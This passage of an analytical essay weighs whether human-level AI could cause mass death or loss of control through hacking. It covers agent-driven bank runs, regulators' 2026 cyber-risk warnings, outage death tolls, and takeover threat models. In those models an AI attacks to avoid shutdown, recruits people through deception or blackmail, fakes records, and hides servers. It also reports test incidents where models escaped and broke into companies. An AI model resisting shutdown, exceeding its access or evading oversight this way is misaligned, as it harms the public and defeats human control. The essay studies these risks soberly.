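Barr was also worried about AI agents that manage people's bank accounts. An agent might move a customer's money as soon as it detects that another bank pays more interest or that the customer's bank is in trouble. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026), in a Chinese-language report on the speech, adds that Barr thought such agents could shorten a bank run to minutes, leaving banks and regulators little time to respond.

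Banks have seen a much milder problem than a run. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorization that the banks could verify. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* calls the actions unauthorized, which is a stronger claim, because an agent that can't prove it has permission may still be doing what its customer asked. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) also describes the problem as difficulty confirming permission. The run is a scenario, and Barr did not report that agents had caused one.

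The danger of such a run depends heavily on how much money the agents control and how similarly they behave, not on speed alone. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and can pay out $20 billion today. If agents manage 5% of the deposits and withdraw them all within a minute, the bank pays out $5 billion and can carry on. If they manage 30% and all react to the same warning, they try to withdraw $30 billion, and the bank runs out of cash before its managers can meet.

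Even if agents could move the money, many people might not let them. Crosman (October 2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical obstacles and customers' inertia made it unlikely that agents would move everyone's deposits soon. Most people rarely change banks. But they would have to overcome that inertia only once, to set up an agent and let it look for better interest rates.

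Banks can also slow agents down. Barr suggested that banks check for clear consent to each kind of action and put technical limits on what agents can do. For example, a bank might let an agent pay bills freely but ask the customer to confirm any transfer above $5,000. This would prevent some fast withdrawals, but a customer asked during a real panic would probably confirm the transfer.

### What financial authorities concluded in 2026

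Official concern about AI grew sharply in 2026. According to Reuters, 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November report on financial stability named AI as an important risk. That figure covers several worries, including cyberattacks, complicated loans for AI projects and a fall in AI companies' shares. It also measures what people in finance fear, which may not match what is likely to happen.

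The most prominent warning came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board. He wrote to G20 finance ministers in August that AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence in markets, according to the Board's summary, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial* that Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once.

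As evidence, Bailey cited the July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*). The break-in was real, but it didn't involve a bank. Martin also notes that, by the end of August, software companies were issuing more patches but nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws on a large scale. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC later reported began in September, and those attacks used weaknesses that were already known.

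The ESRB went further in its July report, concluding that AI had caused a lasting increase in the risk of a cyberattack harming the whole EU financial system, and that there was no fully effective way to deal with it. Its main measurement came from The Last Ones, the easier of AISI's two simulated company networks. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, while the newest could complete them all. The later successes on Zero Energy strengthen the ESRB's argument about models' skill, but they don't show how failures would spread between banks.

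The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) describes three hypothetical scenarios. They are useful for planning, but the ESRB assigns them no probabilities and warns against treating them as predictions. In the mildest, criminals use AI to rob or blackmail smaller banks and cryptocurrency companies. Several cryptocurrency companies lose so much data that some go bankrupt, and regulators have to wind up one bank, but the rest of the financial system keeps working. In the most severe scenario, the whole system is disrupted.

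The Bank of England's July report, as UK Finance summarises it, deals with much the same danger from shared suppliers. The Bank is considering tests in which AI-assisted attacks disrupt many firms at once and leave them less time to respond. In its annual report on Britain's payment systems and the companies that clear and settle trades, the Bank of England (2026) found that both had kept working through a year of unusually volatile markets. However, this doesn't show how well they would cope with an attack, which, unlike volatile prices, could delete a payment company's data.

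In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Yong is somewhat more hopeful about what AI can do for defenders. But banks may not yet be able to use all of AI's speed. A review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that firms still relied on people to decide what to fix first, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

Stanciuc thinks it significant that the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund reached similar conclusions independently. But their agreement doesn't add much if most authorities are relying on the same few AI tests and break-ins. So far the authorities have good evidence that AI can help attackers enter networks and that banks share many suppliers, but only scenarios for what would happen if an AI-assisted attack hit the whole financial system.

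### Stopping and cancelling trades

Since the flash crash, American exchanges have made it easier to stop trading. If the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and if it falls by 20%, the market closes until the next day. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, during the panic over COVID-19. Separate rules pause trading in a single share if its price moves too fast.

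Such pauses give people time to check whether there is a real problem, but they can also increase panic. China introduced similar rules in January 2016, with a 15-minute stop at 5% and a full closure at 7%. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the rules the next day.

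A trading pause is effective against an attack on many firms, because an exchange can stop everyone's trading with one decision. Markets can also stay closed for days or months. The New York Stock Exchange closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it stopped trading shares for more than four months in 1914. But if an attacker has altered the records of who owns which shares, a pause only keeps new trades from adding to the confusion. Someone still has to correct the records before trading can resume.

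Cancelling trades repairs some of the damage, but it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A trader might buy a share for $1 during a crash and sell it a minute later for $20. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still has to deliver a share, and may have to buy one for $40. This is one reason exchanges cancel only extreme trades, and why Knight had to accept most of its losses.

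An exchange can cancel a large number of trades. In March 2022, the price of nickel more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne, and the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of trades. Two trading firms sued it for more than $470 million, but English courts sided with the exchange. But the exchange knew exactly which trades it was cancelling. If an attack corrupted the list of trades, the exchange would first have to reconstruct it from the records of brokers and their customers, and dishonest traders would have a reason to deny the trades that lost them money.

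### Insuring deposits and lending to banks

Deposit insurance removes much of the reason for a run, because insured customers get their money back even if the bank fails. Silicon Valley Bank still suffered a run because so little of the money deposited there was insured. Two days after the bank closed, the US government promised to protect all deposits there and at Signature Bank. This helped calm depositors elsewhere, though it didn't save First Republic.

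Most ordinary customers have less in the bank than the $250,000 deposit insurance limit, so an agent that understood the rules would have little reason to move their money for safety. It might still move the money for a better interest rate. Insurance pays out only when a bank fails, so it doesn't help a customer who can't buy groceries because a sound bank is offline. If a bank has failed and an attacker has altered its records, the insurer must work out how much it owes each customer.

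Many bank failures at once would also be expensive. In June, Barr criticised an expected Federal Reserve plan to relax the rules on how much cash or easily sold assets banks must keep. He warned that more frequent runs could burden deposit insurance funds (Roland, 2026, *US Fed's expected bank-liquidity plan risks harming financial stability, Barr says*). A government can keep its insurance fund from running out by adding money, but taxpayers or other banks would eventually have to pay.

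A central bank can lend to a sound bank that has run out of cash. It can create as much of its own currency as it needs, so it can help many banks at once. By 15 March 2023, American banks had borrowed about $165 billion from the Federal Reserve's two main emergency programmes. But a bank must offer assets as security for the loan, and Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared enough of them. American Banker's *Fed's top regulator calls for discount window readiness by banks* reports Barr's complaint that banks too often learn how to borrow only when it is too late. American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows* describes his later proposal that banks set aside such assets in advance, in proportion to their uninsured deposits. This would be especially useful if agents could start a run at night, since nobody would have to move the assets during the emergency.

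In November 1985, a software error corrupted the Bank of New York's records of trades in US government bonds, so the bank kept paying for bonds but could not deliver them to buyers and collect their money. The Federal Reserve lent it about $23 billion overnight, secured by nearly everything the bank owned. Staff repaired the software, and the bank's main loss was about $5 million in interest. The loan worked because the problem affected one bank for about a day, and the Federal Reserve could tell what the bank owned. If attackers corrupted the records of fifty banks, or the central bank's own payment system, lending might be much harder.

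### Restoring the records

Banks can use backups to restore deleted or altered records. Some American banks also keep a daily copy of customer accounts in a separate, protected store through an industry project called Sheltered Harbor. If an attack deletes a bank's records at noon, the bank may lose only that morning's transactions, and it can recover most of those from other banks and shops.

An attacker who changes records slowly could do more harm. Suppose an intruder alters a bank's accounts for 30 days before anyone notices. The last clean backup is then a month old, and if the bank handles 10 million transactions a day, it must check 300 million. Even if computers can match 99.9% of these with other institutions' records, people must settle the remaining 300,000. At half an hour each, that would take 150,000 hours, or about a month for 1,000 people. AI could do some of this work, but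 customers and courts would want to know why they should trust the result.

Large attacks may damage the computers as well as the data on them. Bailey wants firms to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software. Martin describes a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of serious threats, in which attackers overwrite data across important financial systems. Restoring those systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

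Backups that work for one bank might fail if many banks need them at once. A recovery company with enough spare computers for five banks can't serve fifty, however good its contracts are. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow advises firms to test whether their backup systems would cope if other firms relied on the same provider.

Courts and governments can also help undo financial damage. If a thief transfers a million dollars to another account, a court can order the bank to reverse the transfer, even if the bank's records show the money as the thief's. A government can extend the deadlines for debts, or order banks to honour last week's balances while they investigate. Legal orders can't undo physical damage, such as a wrecked power station, in this way. But a court needs good evidence of who owned what, and stolen money may already be in a country that won't cooperate. If attackers altered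 the main records and every backup, people might have to rely on old statements, payslips and tax returns.

People can often find temporary workarounds when a firm's systems fail. When a ransomware attack struck the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, in November 2023, staff reportedly sent details of its bond trades across Manhattan on a USB stick. The brokerage temporarily owed another bank about $9 billion, and ICBC provided money to cover the debt. This was a serious attack on an important firm, but the US government bond market kept working. Carrying data by hand would be less useful if a hundred firms needed to do it at once, especially if each firm was unsure whether the others' data was correct.

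### The scale of harm that the evidence supports

Judging by past cases, a single firm could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in an hour, and a run can destroy a large bank within two days. A successful attack on a common supplier could plausibly cost billions and interrupt services at many firms for days, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did by accident in 2024. None of this requires AI that is cleverer than people, and cheap AI agents could make such attacks more frequent.

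A crisis as bad as the one in 2008 is possible but much less certain. In 2008, banks had lost real money on bad mortgages, and correcting a database would not have brought it back. An attack on records would leave a country's houses, factories and workers as they were, so a sound economy should recover once people restored the records. An attack might still start a deep recession if banks were already weak or investors had borrowed too much, because forced sales and runs could continue after the computers were working again.

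A country can get by for months without most of its banks. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, and people kept trading by accepting one another's cheques, which the banks could not process until the strike ended. Shops and pubs often knew their customers well enough to judge who would pay. This would be harder today because many payments require a working computer network and many sellers never meet their customers.

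No known attack, with or without AI, has corrupted the records of a whole financial system. The British worst case, in which recovery takes years, goes well beyond past experience, although the shared suppliers that might make it possible exist. Its effects would depend mostly on how long people went without wages and companies could not pay for supplies.

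## Whether such damage could become a catastrophe

The fifth premise is that the damage can grow into a catastrophe, which means at least ten million deaths. No cyberattack or computer failure has killed close to that many people. About 62 million people die in the world each year, so ten million more deaths would raise the global death rate by about a sixth if spread over a year, or nearly triple it if they all occurred within a month.

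*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks claims of this kind into steps in which something goes wrong, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The paper is about extinction and the permanent loss of human influence, but the method works equally well for ten million deaths. There is good evidence that AI can break into networks and that failures spread through shared software, but much less that people would be unable to restore essential services before millions died.

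### Two worldwide computer failures

NotPetya, a program that the US and British governments blame on the Russian military, began to spread on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It copied itself across company networks and scrambled the data on each machine. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the program kept no key to restore the data. The White House later put the worldwide cost at more than $10 billion.

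The shipping company Maersk, which had close to a fifth of the world's container capacity, lost nearly its whole network to NotPetya. It recovered the network's central directory only because one copy, in Ghana, had been offline during a power cut. Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Meanwhile they took bookings by hand, and Maersk's chairman later said that its volume had fallen by only 20%. The drug company Merck couldn't make enough of one vaccine, so it borrowed doses from a US government stockpile. Nobody has confirmed a death from the attack.

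The faulty update that CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024 came closer to testing what happens when many systems fail at once. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the fix, so someone had to restart each one and delete a file. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers later found signs of disruption at about a third of the more than 2,000 American hospitals they examined, though most of the affected services were back within six hours. Nearly all the computers were working again within ten days, and power stations and waterworks mostly kept running.

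The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of those running Windows. If each took 15 minutes to repair, 100,000 technicians could have fixed them in about 21 hours of work each. If the update had crashed every Windows computer, the same technicians would have needed about a year of full-time work. They would have started with hospitals, and many more people would have helped. But recovery gets much slower when everyone needs the same experts at once.

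It was also a mild test because the data survived, the cause was public within hours, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs. An attacker might also destroy backups or break into the repaired machines again.

### How many people outages kill

Sotala knew of no cyberattack that had directly caused deaths, but some evidence now links attacks on hospitals to deaths. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 older or disabled American patients from 2016 to 2021. After criminals attacked a laboratory company in June 2024, a London hospital trust concluded that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

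Power failures can kill many more people because so much else depends on electricity.

| Power failure | People affected | Longest outages | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | 8 million | about a day | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, February 2021 | about 10 million | several days | 246 | 25 |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 3.3 million | about 11 months | 2,975 | 900 |

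The New York figure is an estimate by the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell. The Texas figure is the state's count for the winter storm that caused the outages, and some estimates are nearly three times as high. The Puerto Rico figure, from researchers at George Washington University, covers about the first six months after Hurricane Maria.

Ten million deaths worldwide would be about 1,200 per million people. If the whole world went through what Puerto Rico did, about 7.4 million people would die, a little short of the ten million that would count as a catastrophe. If only the United States did, about 300,000 would die.

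The comparison is rough. The hurricane itself killed some of the people in the Puerto Rico estimate, and many customers had power again long before the last ones did. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel, generators and repair crews from a mainland that was working normally. In a worldwide outage nobody could send that help, so the death rate might be far higher. A wider outage therefore puts more people in danger and leaves fewer people able to rescue them.

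Studies of larger outages are less certain. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which malicious software damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. They estimated the economic loss at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. They expected more deaths as health and safety systems failed, but did not estimate how many.

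A much more alarming claim is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the national grid. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman cited a similar figure from a novel. The chairman of a commission on electromagnetic attacks replied that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. This was one expert's guess about how many people could live without modern infrastructure, not a forecast of how long repairs would take.

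### What would have to go wrong at once

Water systems need electric pumps, and their storage tanks often hold only about a day's supply. Hospitals have generators, but many keep only a few days' fuel, and fuel stations need electricity too. Food shops depend on frequent deliveries. A two-day outage is mostly an inconvenience for healthy people, but if it lasted two months, they could be left without clean water or food.

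Sick people have less time. About 4 million people worldwide depend on dialysis, and most would die within weeks without it. Roughly 9 million have type 1 diabetes and need insulin, though many have a supply at home. If medical care and supplies stopped almost everywhere for two months, deaths in these two groups alone might approach ten million.

Food would matter more over a longer period. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure, listing cyberattacks as one possible cause. In their model, harvests of the main crops fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, while farmers still had stocks of fuel and fertiliser, and by 35 to 48% once those ran out. People could make up some of the loss by eating grain that now feeds animals, but they would have to move it to the cities with very little fuel.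 A famine could kill far more than ten million people.

An attack on networks could cause a catastrophe if essential services failed in many countries and stayed down for weeks or months, and if people couldn't repair them. Each of these conditions is hard to meet. Electricity grids are much less uniform than office computers. The mainland United States has three main grids, with many companies running equipment of different makes and ages, and an attack that works on one company's equipment may fail on another's. People can also run some of the equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and closed the switches themselves, restoring power within about six hours.

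Physical damage takes longer to repair. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and a replacement may take years to arrive. But destroying equipment through a network is harder than switching it off, partly because some safety devices work without software.

Cheap copies of an expert hacker would help an attacker most by letting them attack more targets for longer. A human team can study only a few power companies at a time, whereas thousands of copies could study every grid and attack again after each repair. But engineers can disconnect a substation from the computer network so that the copies can't reach it. Disconnecting substations might make the grid slower and less reliable for months without shutting it down. Killing millions of people would probably also require widespread damage to equipment, which nobody has shown AI can cause.

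### An AI that needs the electricity on

An AI with its own goals also has a reason to avoid such an attack. Sotala points out that destroying civilization would be of little use to an AI that depended on power plants run by people and couldn't build or run its own. To benefit from the attack, the AI would have to be able to rebuild whatever it needed afterwards.

AI also depends on people for hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, its cluster of 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Most came from hardware problems, and technicians replaced the faulty parts. An AI without technicians or new chips would gradually lose the machines it runs on, even if it somehow kept its power supply.

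Sotala also distinguishes attacks by how selectively they do harm. A gun harms whoever it hits, while an attack on the whole economy harms everyone who relies on it, including an AI that needs it for electricity. The better an AI can limit the harm to its opponents, the less reason it has to hold back. By this reasoning, a worldwide power failure, which is the most plausible way for hacking to kill millions, would be an especially bad choice for an AI that runs in data centres. It would do better to leave the grid alone or disable only the parts its opponents need.

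This restraint could fail if the AI expected people to destroy it soon. Sotala suggests that it might then attack without knowing whether it could rebuild, provided it thought its values had a better chance if it survived. Threatening to shut down a suspicious AI could therefore provoke an attack, so it would be safer to cut off its access first.

The skill an AI needs to take control also depends on its values. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi might be willing to kill everyone who could interrupt it. One that cares about the happiness of people now alive would have to take control without killing many of them, which is probably harder.

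In a comment on Sotala's post, the AI researcher Vadim Kosoy noted that infrastructure is becoming more automated. Automation makes it easier for an AI to survive without people, and it also gives the AI more to attack. An AI's dependence on people is good protection now, but it may not last. It doesn't protect against an AI that ignores the consequences of its actions, like the models that attacked real companies during tests in 2026.

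### Property, human allies and the off switch

Losing control to AI is a different outcome from mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent loss of control as a lasting loss of meaningful human influence over civilization's direction, with no realistic way to regain it. People might survive this and even live comfortably.

In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes how human-level AIs might cause a catastrophe. People do most of the work for the AIs, because running them is profitable, and may even put them in charge of robots and military drones. But if the AIs' plans became obvious too early, people could bomb or switch off the sites that hold most of the servers. The AIs therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference.

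AIs might get a headquarters by recruiting people through deception, blackmail or honest offers of money and better treatment later. A person would officially own the property, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. Or the AIs might exploit security holes in their own company's servers and fake the records so that they appeared to be working for the company. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

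Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't remove the danger. If human-level AI existed but people ran few copies, there would be a lot of spare computing power and little competition for it, a situation he describes, in Carl Shulman's words, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One escaped AI could copy itself to a few servers, find some human helpers, and use its earnings to rent more servers.

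The claim about human helpers is easy to believe. In 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for keeping laptops in her home so that North Korean workers could pose as Americans. The scheme fooled over 300 companies and brought in about $17 million. People will host equipment for strangers if the pay is good, though investigators found this operation.

Hiding the servers is harder. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips uses up to about 14 kilowatts. If a million copies need 330,000 to 500,000 such chips, they would use roughly 600 to 900 megawatts, which is close to the output of a nuclear reactor. The electricity company would know where that power was going. Ten thousand copies would need only 6 to 9 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in a large data centre. AIs that secretly diverted 1% of a company's million chips could run 20,000 to 30,000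 copies. That might be enough for a serious hacking campaign, but hardly for the army Karnofsky has in mind, unless they could expand before anyone noticed.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging the servers, but he doubts that this would be enough, because a large population of AIs could probably find some way to protect itself. Turning a model off everywhere might also do a lot of harm if a hospital, a bank and a power company all rely on it, and their managers would want strong evidence first. This is a good reason to practise working without AI before an emergency, because a company that can manage without its AI for a week can switch it off on mere suspicion.

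Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Amodei warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. That would be a disaster, but it might not be permanent. People would still control power stations, cables and chip factories, and they could shut down parts of the network and rebuild them. Whether they could do this before food and medicine ran out depends on how much they relied on the internet to supply them.

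### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that has long studied nuclear war, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

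The team found that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and cold. It concluded that ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, since people could move towards the poles. The team found it plausible that an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, although isolated communities would be hard to reach. It also found that a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get factories to produce them without anyone stopping it.

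Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is a strong argument against casual talk of extinction. It also makes some estimates look high, including one Franzen reports from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI causing extinction within ten years above 10%. But Vermeer thinks extinction is possible, and his team didn't estimate a probability.

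The study is much less reassuring about ten million deaths, because that is only about one person in 800. An attacker could kill that many without hunting down survivors, so it wouldn't need to outlast society. A careless AI wouldn't even need to intend the deaths. Of RAND's four requirements, only control over physical systems is clearly necessary for this smaller catastrophe. The nuclear war that failed RAND's test would easily kill more than ten million people. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports RAND's view that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it the power to make decisions and enough access to critical systems.

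### Ability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AI would get that access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, or its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing but deny that power follows automatically, since people can decide what a system may access.

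"AI as Normal Technology" notes that engineers already have many ways to limit a system's power. They can give it only the access it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something unusual happens. Organizations also tend to test a system on unimportant work first. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would stop using it long before anyone would trust it to run a factory. A later guide in the newsletter of the same name adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

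The distinction between capability and power is a good answer to stories in which a clever machine simply ends up running the world. It works less well against hacking, which is the skill of gaining access that nobody granted. The models in Anthropic's test incidents, for example, got into systems that nobody had meant them to reach. The distinction holds up much better in the physical world, where a model that steals a password to a power company's network still doesn't control the company's repair crew.

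Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about the danger from human attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they point out that attackers can skip the slow process by which companies adopt AI, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk. They note that teenagers once brought down major websites, and that society recovered by improving software and patching, not by restricting computers. They want governments to pay for the same kind of work now. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this resilience the most neglected defence.

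They are more dismissive of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. But the label describes the kind of uncertainty, not its size, and astronomers were right to keep watching the asteroid. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, objects to giving such risks a low priority and rejects the claim that people can control AI well enough without giving it the right goals.

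The essay's reassurance has two exceptions. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. That exception doesn't affect an argument about human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and this exception does affect such an argument.

### Where the large death tolls come from

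Salib is more pessimistic and thinks AI without self-improvement could be dangerous "on the order of nuclear war or pandemics". Those events can differ greatly in scale. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while a 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia found that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Both death tolls meet the ten-million standard for a catastrophe.

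But Salib doesn't estimate how many people hacking could kill. He lists hacking and deception next to AI control of weapons, and adds that people might use AI for bioterrorism or chemical warfare. The other well-known accounts also turn to weapons, or something equally physical, when they reach the deaths:

| Account | What hacking, money or persuasion provides | What kills people |
|---|---|---|
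| Sotala | Factories to rebuild with afterwards | Disease |
| Cold Takes | Servers, property, allies and control of equipment | Robots, military equipment and advanced weapons |
| Salib | Access and deception | Weapons, including chemical and biological ones |
| RAND, in Scientific American | Control of physical systems and human help | Nuclear war, disease or greenhouse gases |

None of them shows that an attack confined to computer networks or financial markets could kill ten million people. Financial damage is the least plausible cause of so many deaths, since a country can ration food and postpone debts while it repairs its banks. A long power failure across many countries is more plausible, but the evidence for it comes from much smaller outages and from models that assume the grids have already failed.

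Biological weapons are a separate route to mass death, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current models already make them more likely. That would be a reason to worry about human-level AI even if every network were secure, but it doesn't strengthen the argument about networks.

Hacking could still lead to mass death by starting a war. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked their satellites and radars, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. An attacker might try to cause a similar false alarm, or a government might blame a rival for an AI's attack on its power grid and retaliate. In both cases, people would have to decide to attack, and how likely they are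 to do so depends mostly on how hostile the countries already are and how much time their leaders have to check what happened.

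## What a slow takeoff would and would not make safer

If AI took twenty years to go from human level to far beyond it, governments would have time to set up hotlines between military commands, buy spare transformers and store copies of hospital records offline. But people would not have more time to react once an attack began. An officer looking at a false missile alert, for example, would have no more time to check it than today. The safety benefit of a slow takeoff therefore depends on how well people prepare.

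### Why slowness should help

Mennen thought that without an intelligence explosion, an AI that tried to seize power would have a smaller lead over people and be more likely to fail. That would make containment (keeping an AI on machines it can't leave and watching what it does there) more useful, though he considered it pretty much hopeless after an explosion. He also thought people might see the danger coming, because the AI's abilities would not jump.

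He expected it to be easier to give such an AI the right goals, partly because people could watch for mistakes and correct them. A weaker AI is also worse at exploiting the difference between what people asked for and what they meant. If a company tells a human-level AI to reduce customer complaints, the AI might hide the complaint form, but a manager would probably notice within days. A far more capable AI might find a method that no manager would notice.

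The break-ins during tests in 2026 were warnings of this kind. They did limited damage and developers could study them, though Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its own.

Human-level AI could also help with safety research. Thousands of copies could spend every night looking for ways around a safeguard, and each morning people could fix whatever the copies had found. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a LessWrong post, describes a hopeful view in which such systems are a fairly safe source of enormous amounts of data for alignment researchers.

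Mennen suggested that early safety work might concentrate on scenarios with an intelligence explosion, because people could handle the dangers of other scenarios at the last minute. This is reasonable for problems with quick solutions but less convincing for hacking, because a hospital can't replace all its old equipment at the last minute.

A reader of Mennen's essay pointed out that if progress stalled near the human level, companies would probably sell many such AIs around the world for different purposes. Mennen agreed and added that many AIs might then gain a decisive advantage over people without gaining one over each other. That may be better than having a single AI in charge, since rival AIs can restrain one another, but people would still survive only as long as the AIs found it convenient.

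### How fast AI improves and how fast it acts

Takeoff speed tells us little about how fast an AI of a given ability can do things.

Even in a takeoff that anyone would call slow, a large attack could take less than a day. Suppose the longest hacking job a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, grows by only three hours a year. Breaking into a certain kind of company network takes an expert 20 hours, so every new model fails for six years, and in the seventh year one succeeds. At 9 a.m. an attacker starts 10,000 copies of that model, each working on a different company. If each copy needs 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's hardest test network, the attacker is inside about 10,000 networks shortly after midnight.

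Conversely, an AI might improve enormously in a month but then wait years for a clinical trial or a new chip factory.

In the hacking example, defenders had six years to patch their software, separate their networks and make offline backups. A company that did so would be fairly safe on Monday, but one that planned to act when the danger became obvious would have about fifteen hours. It also wouldn't get any warning from the steady trend unless somebody had worked out that 20 hours was the level that mattered.

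Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* argues that continuous progress can still be dangerous, just as the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous but you wouldn't want to ski down it. Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He predicted significantly superhuman AI within another year. That counts as slow here, but a hospital that replaces its computers every five years could still have the same machines at the end of it.

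### Whether people would use the time

Krakovna doubted that slow progress would keep people in control. Governments and universities respond slowly to change, and she thought they might fail to keep up even if AI took months or years to reach or pass human level. People are also bad at coordinating. Even if most developers agreed to go slowly, a malicious group or an overexcited researcher could still go too far.

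She was also less optimistic than Mennen about containment. Developers would have to keep an AI off the internet, which is difficult when it runs on a large cluster or in the cloud. The precautions would be so inconvenient that many researchers would be tempted to skip them. Today's developers have stronger commercial reasons to skip them, since customers want agents that can browse the web and use their email.

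Extra time can also make people more dependent on AI. A power company that has used AI agents for ten years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to run the control room without them.

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that the period when AI is roughly human-level could itself be fatal. An escaped AI might need much less computing power to run many fast copies of itself than to train a smarter successor, so it could run the copies long before it could train the successor. The copies could then work together on dangerous technology such as nanotechnology.

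One commenter replied that this relies on an unstated assumption about speed, because human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person for decades. The objection was fair, but current systems are much faster than that. The post's argument is weaker for nanotechnology, because fast thinking doesn't by itself provide a laboratory or make experiments finish sooner. It is stronger for hacking, where the AI needs only computers.

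If the human-level period is dangerous, making it longer can increase the total risk. The extra time is valuable only if people use it to make each year safer than the last. With a constant 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance is about 4% over two years but about 33% over twenty. If preparations reduce the yearly risk by a fifth each year, the twenty-year total falls to about 9%. A slow takeoff would still be worthwhile if a fast one carried a larger risk than that.

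### Whether one project could still pull ahead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project might gain such an advantage even if takeoff is slow. A slow takeoff had been expected to make this unlikely, because many projects would improve together and none could out-invent the rest of the world.

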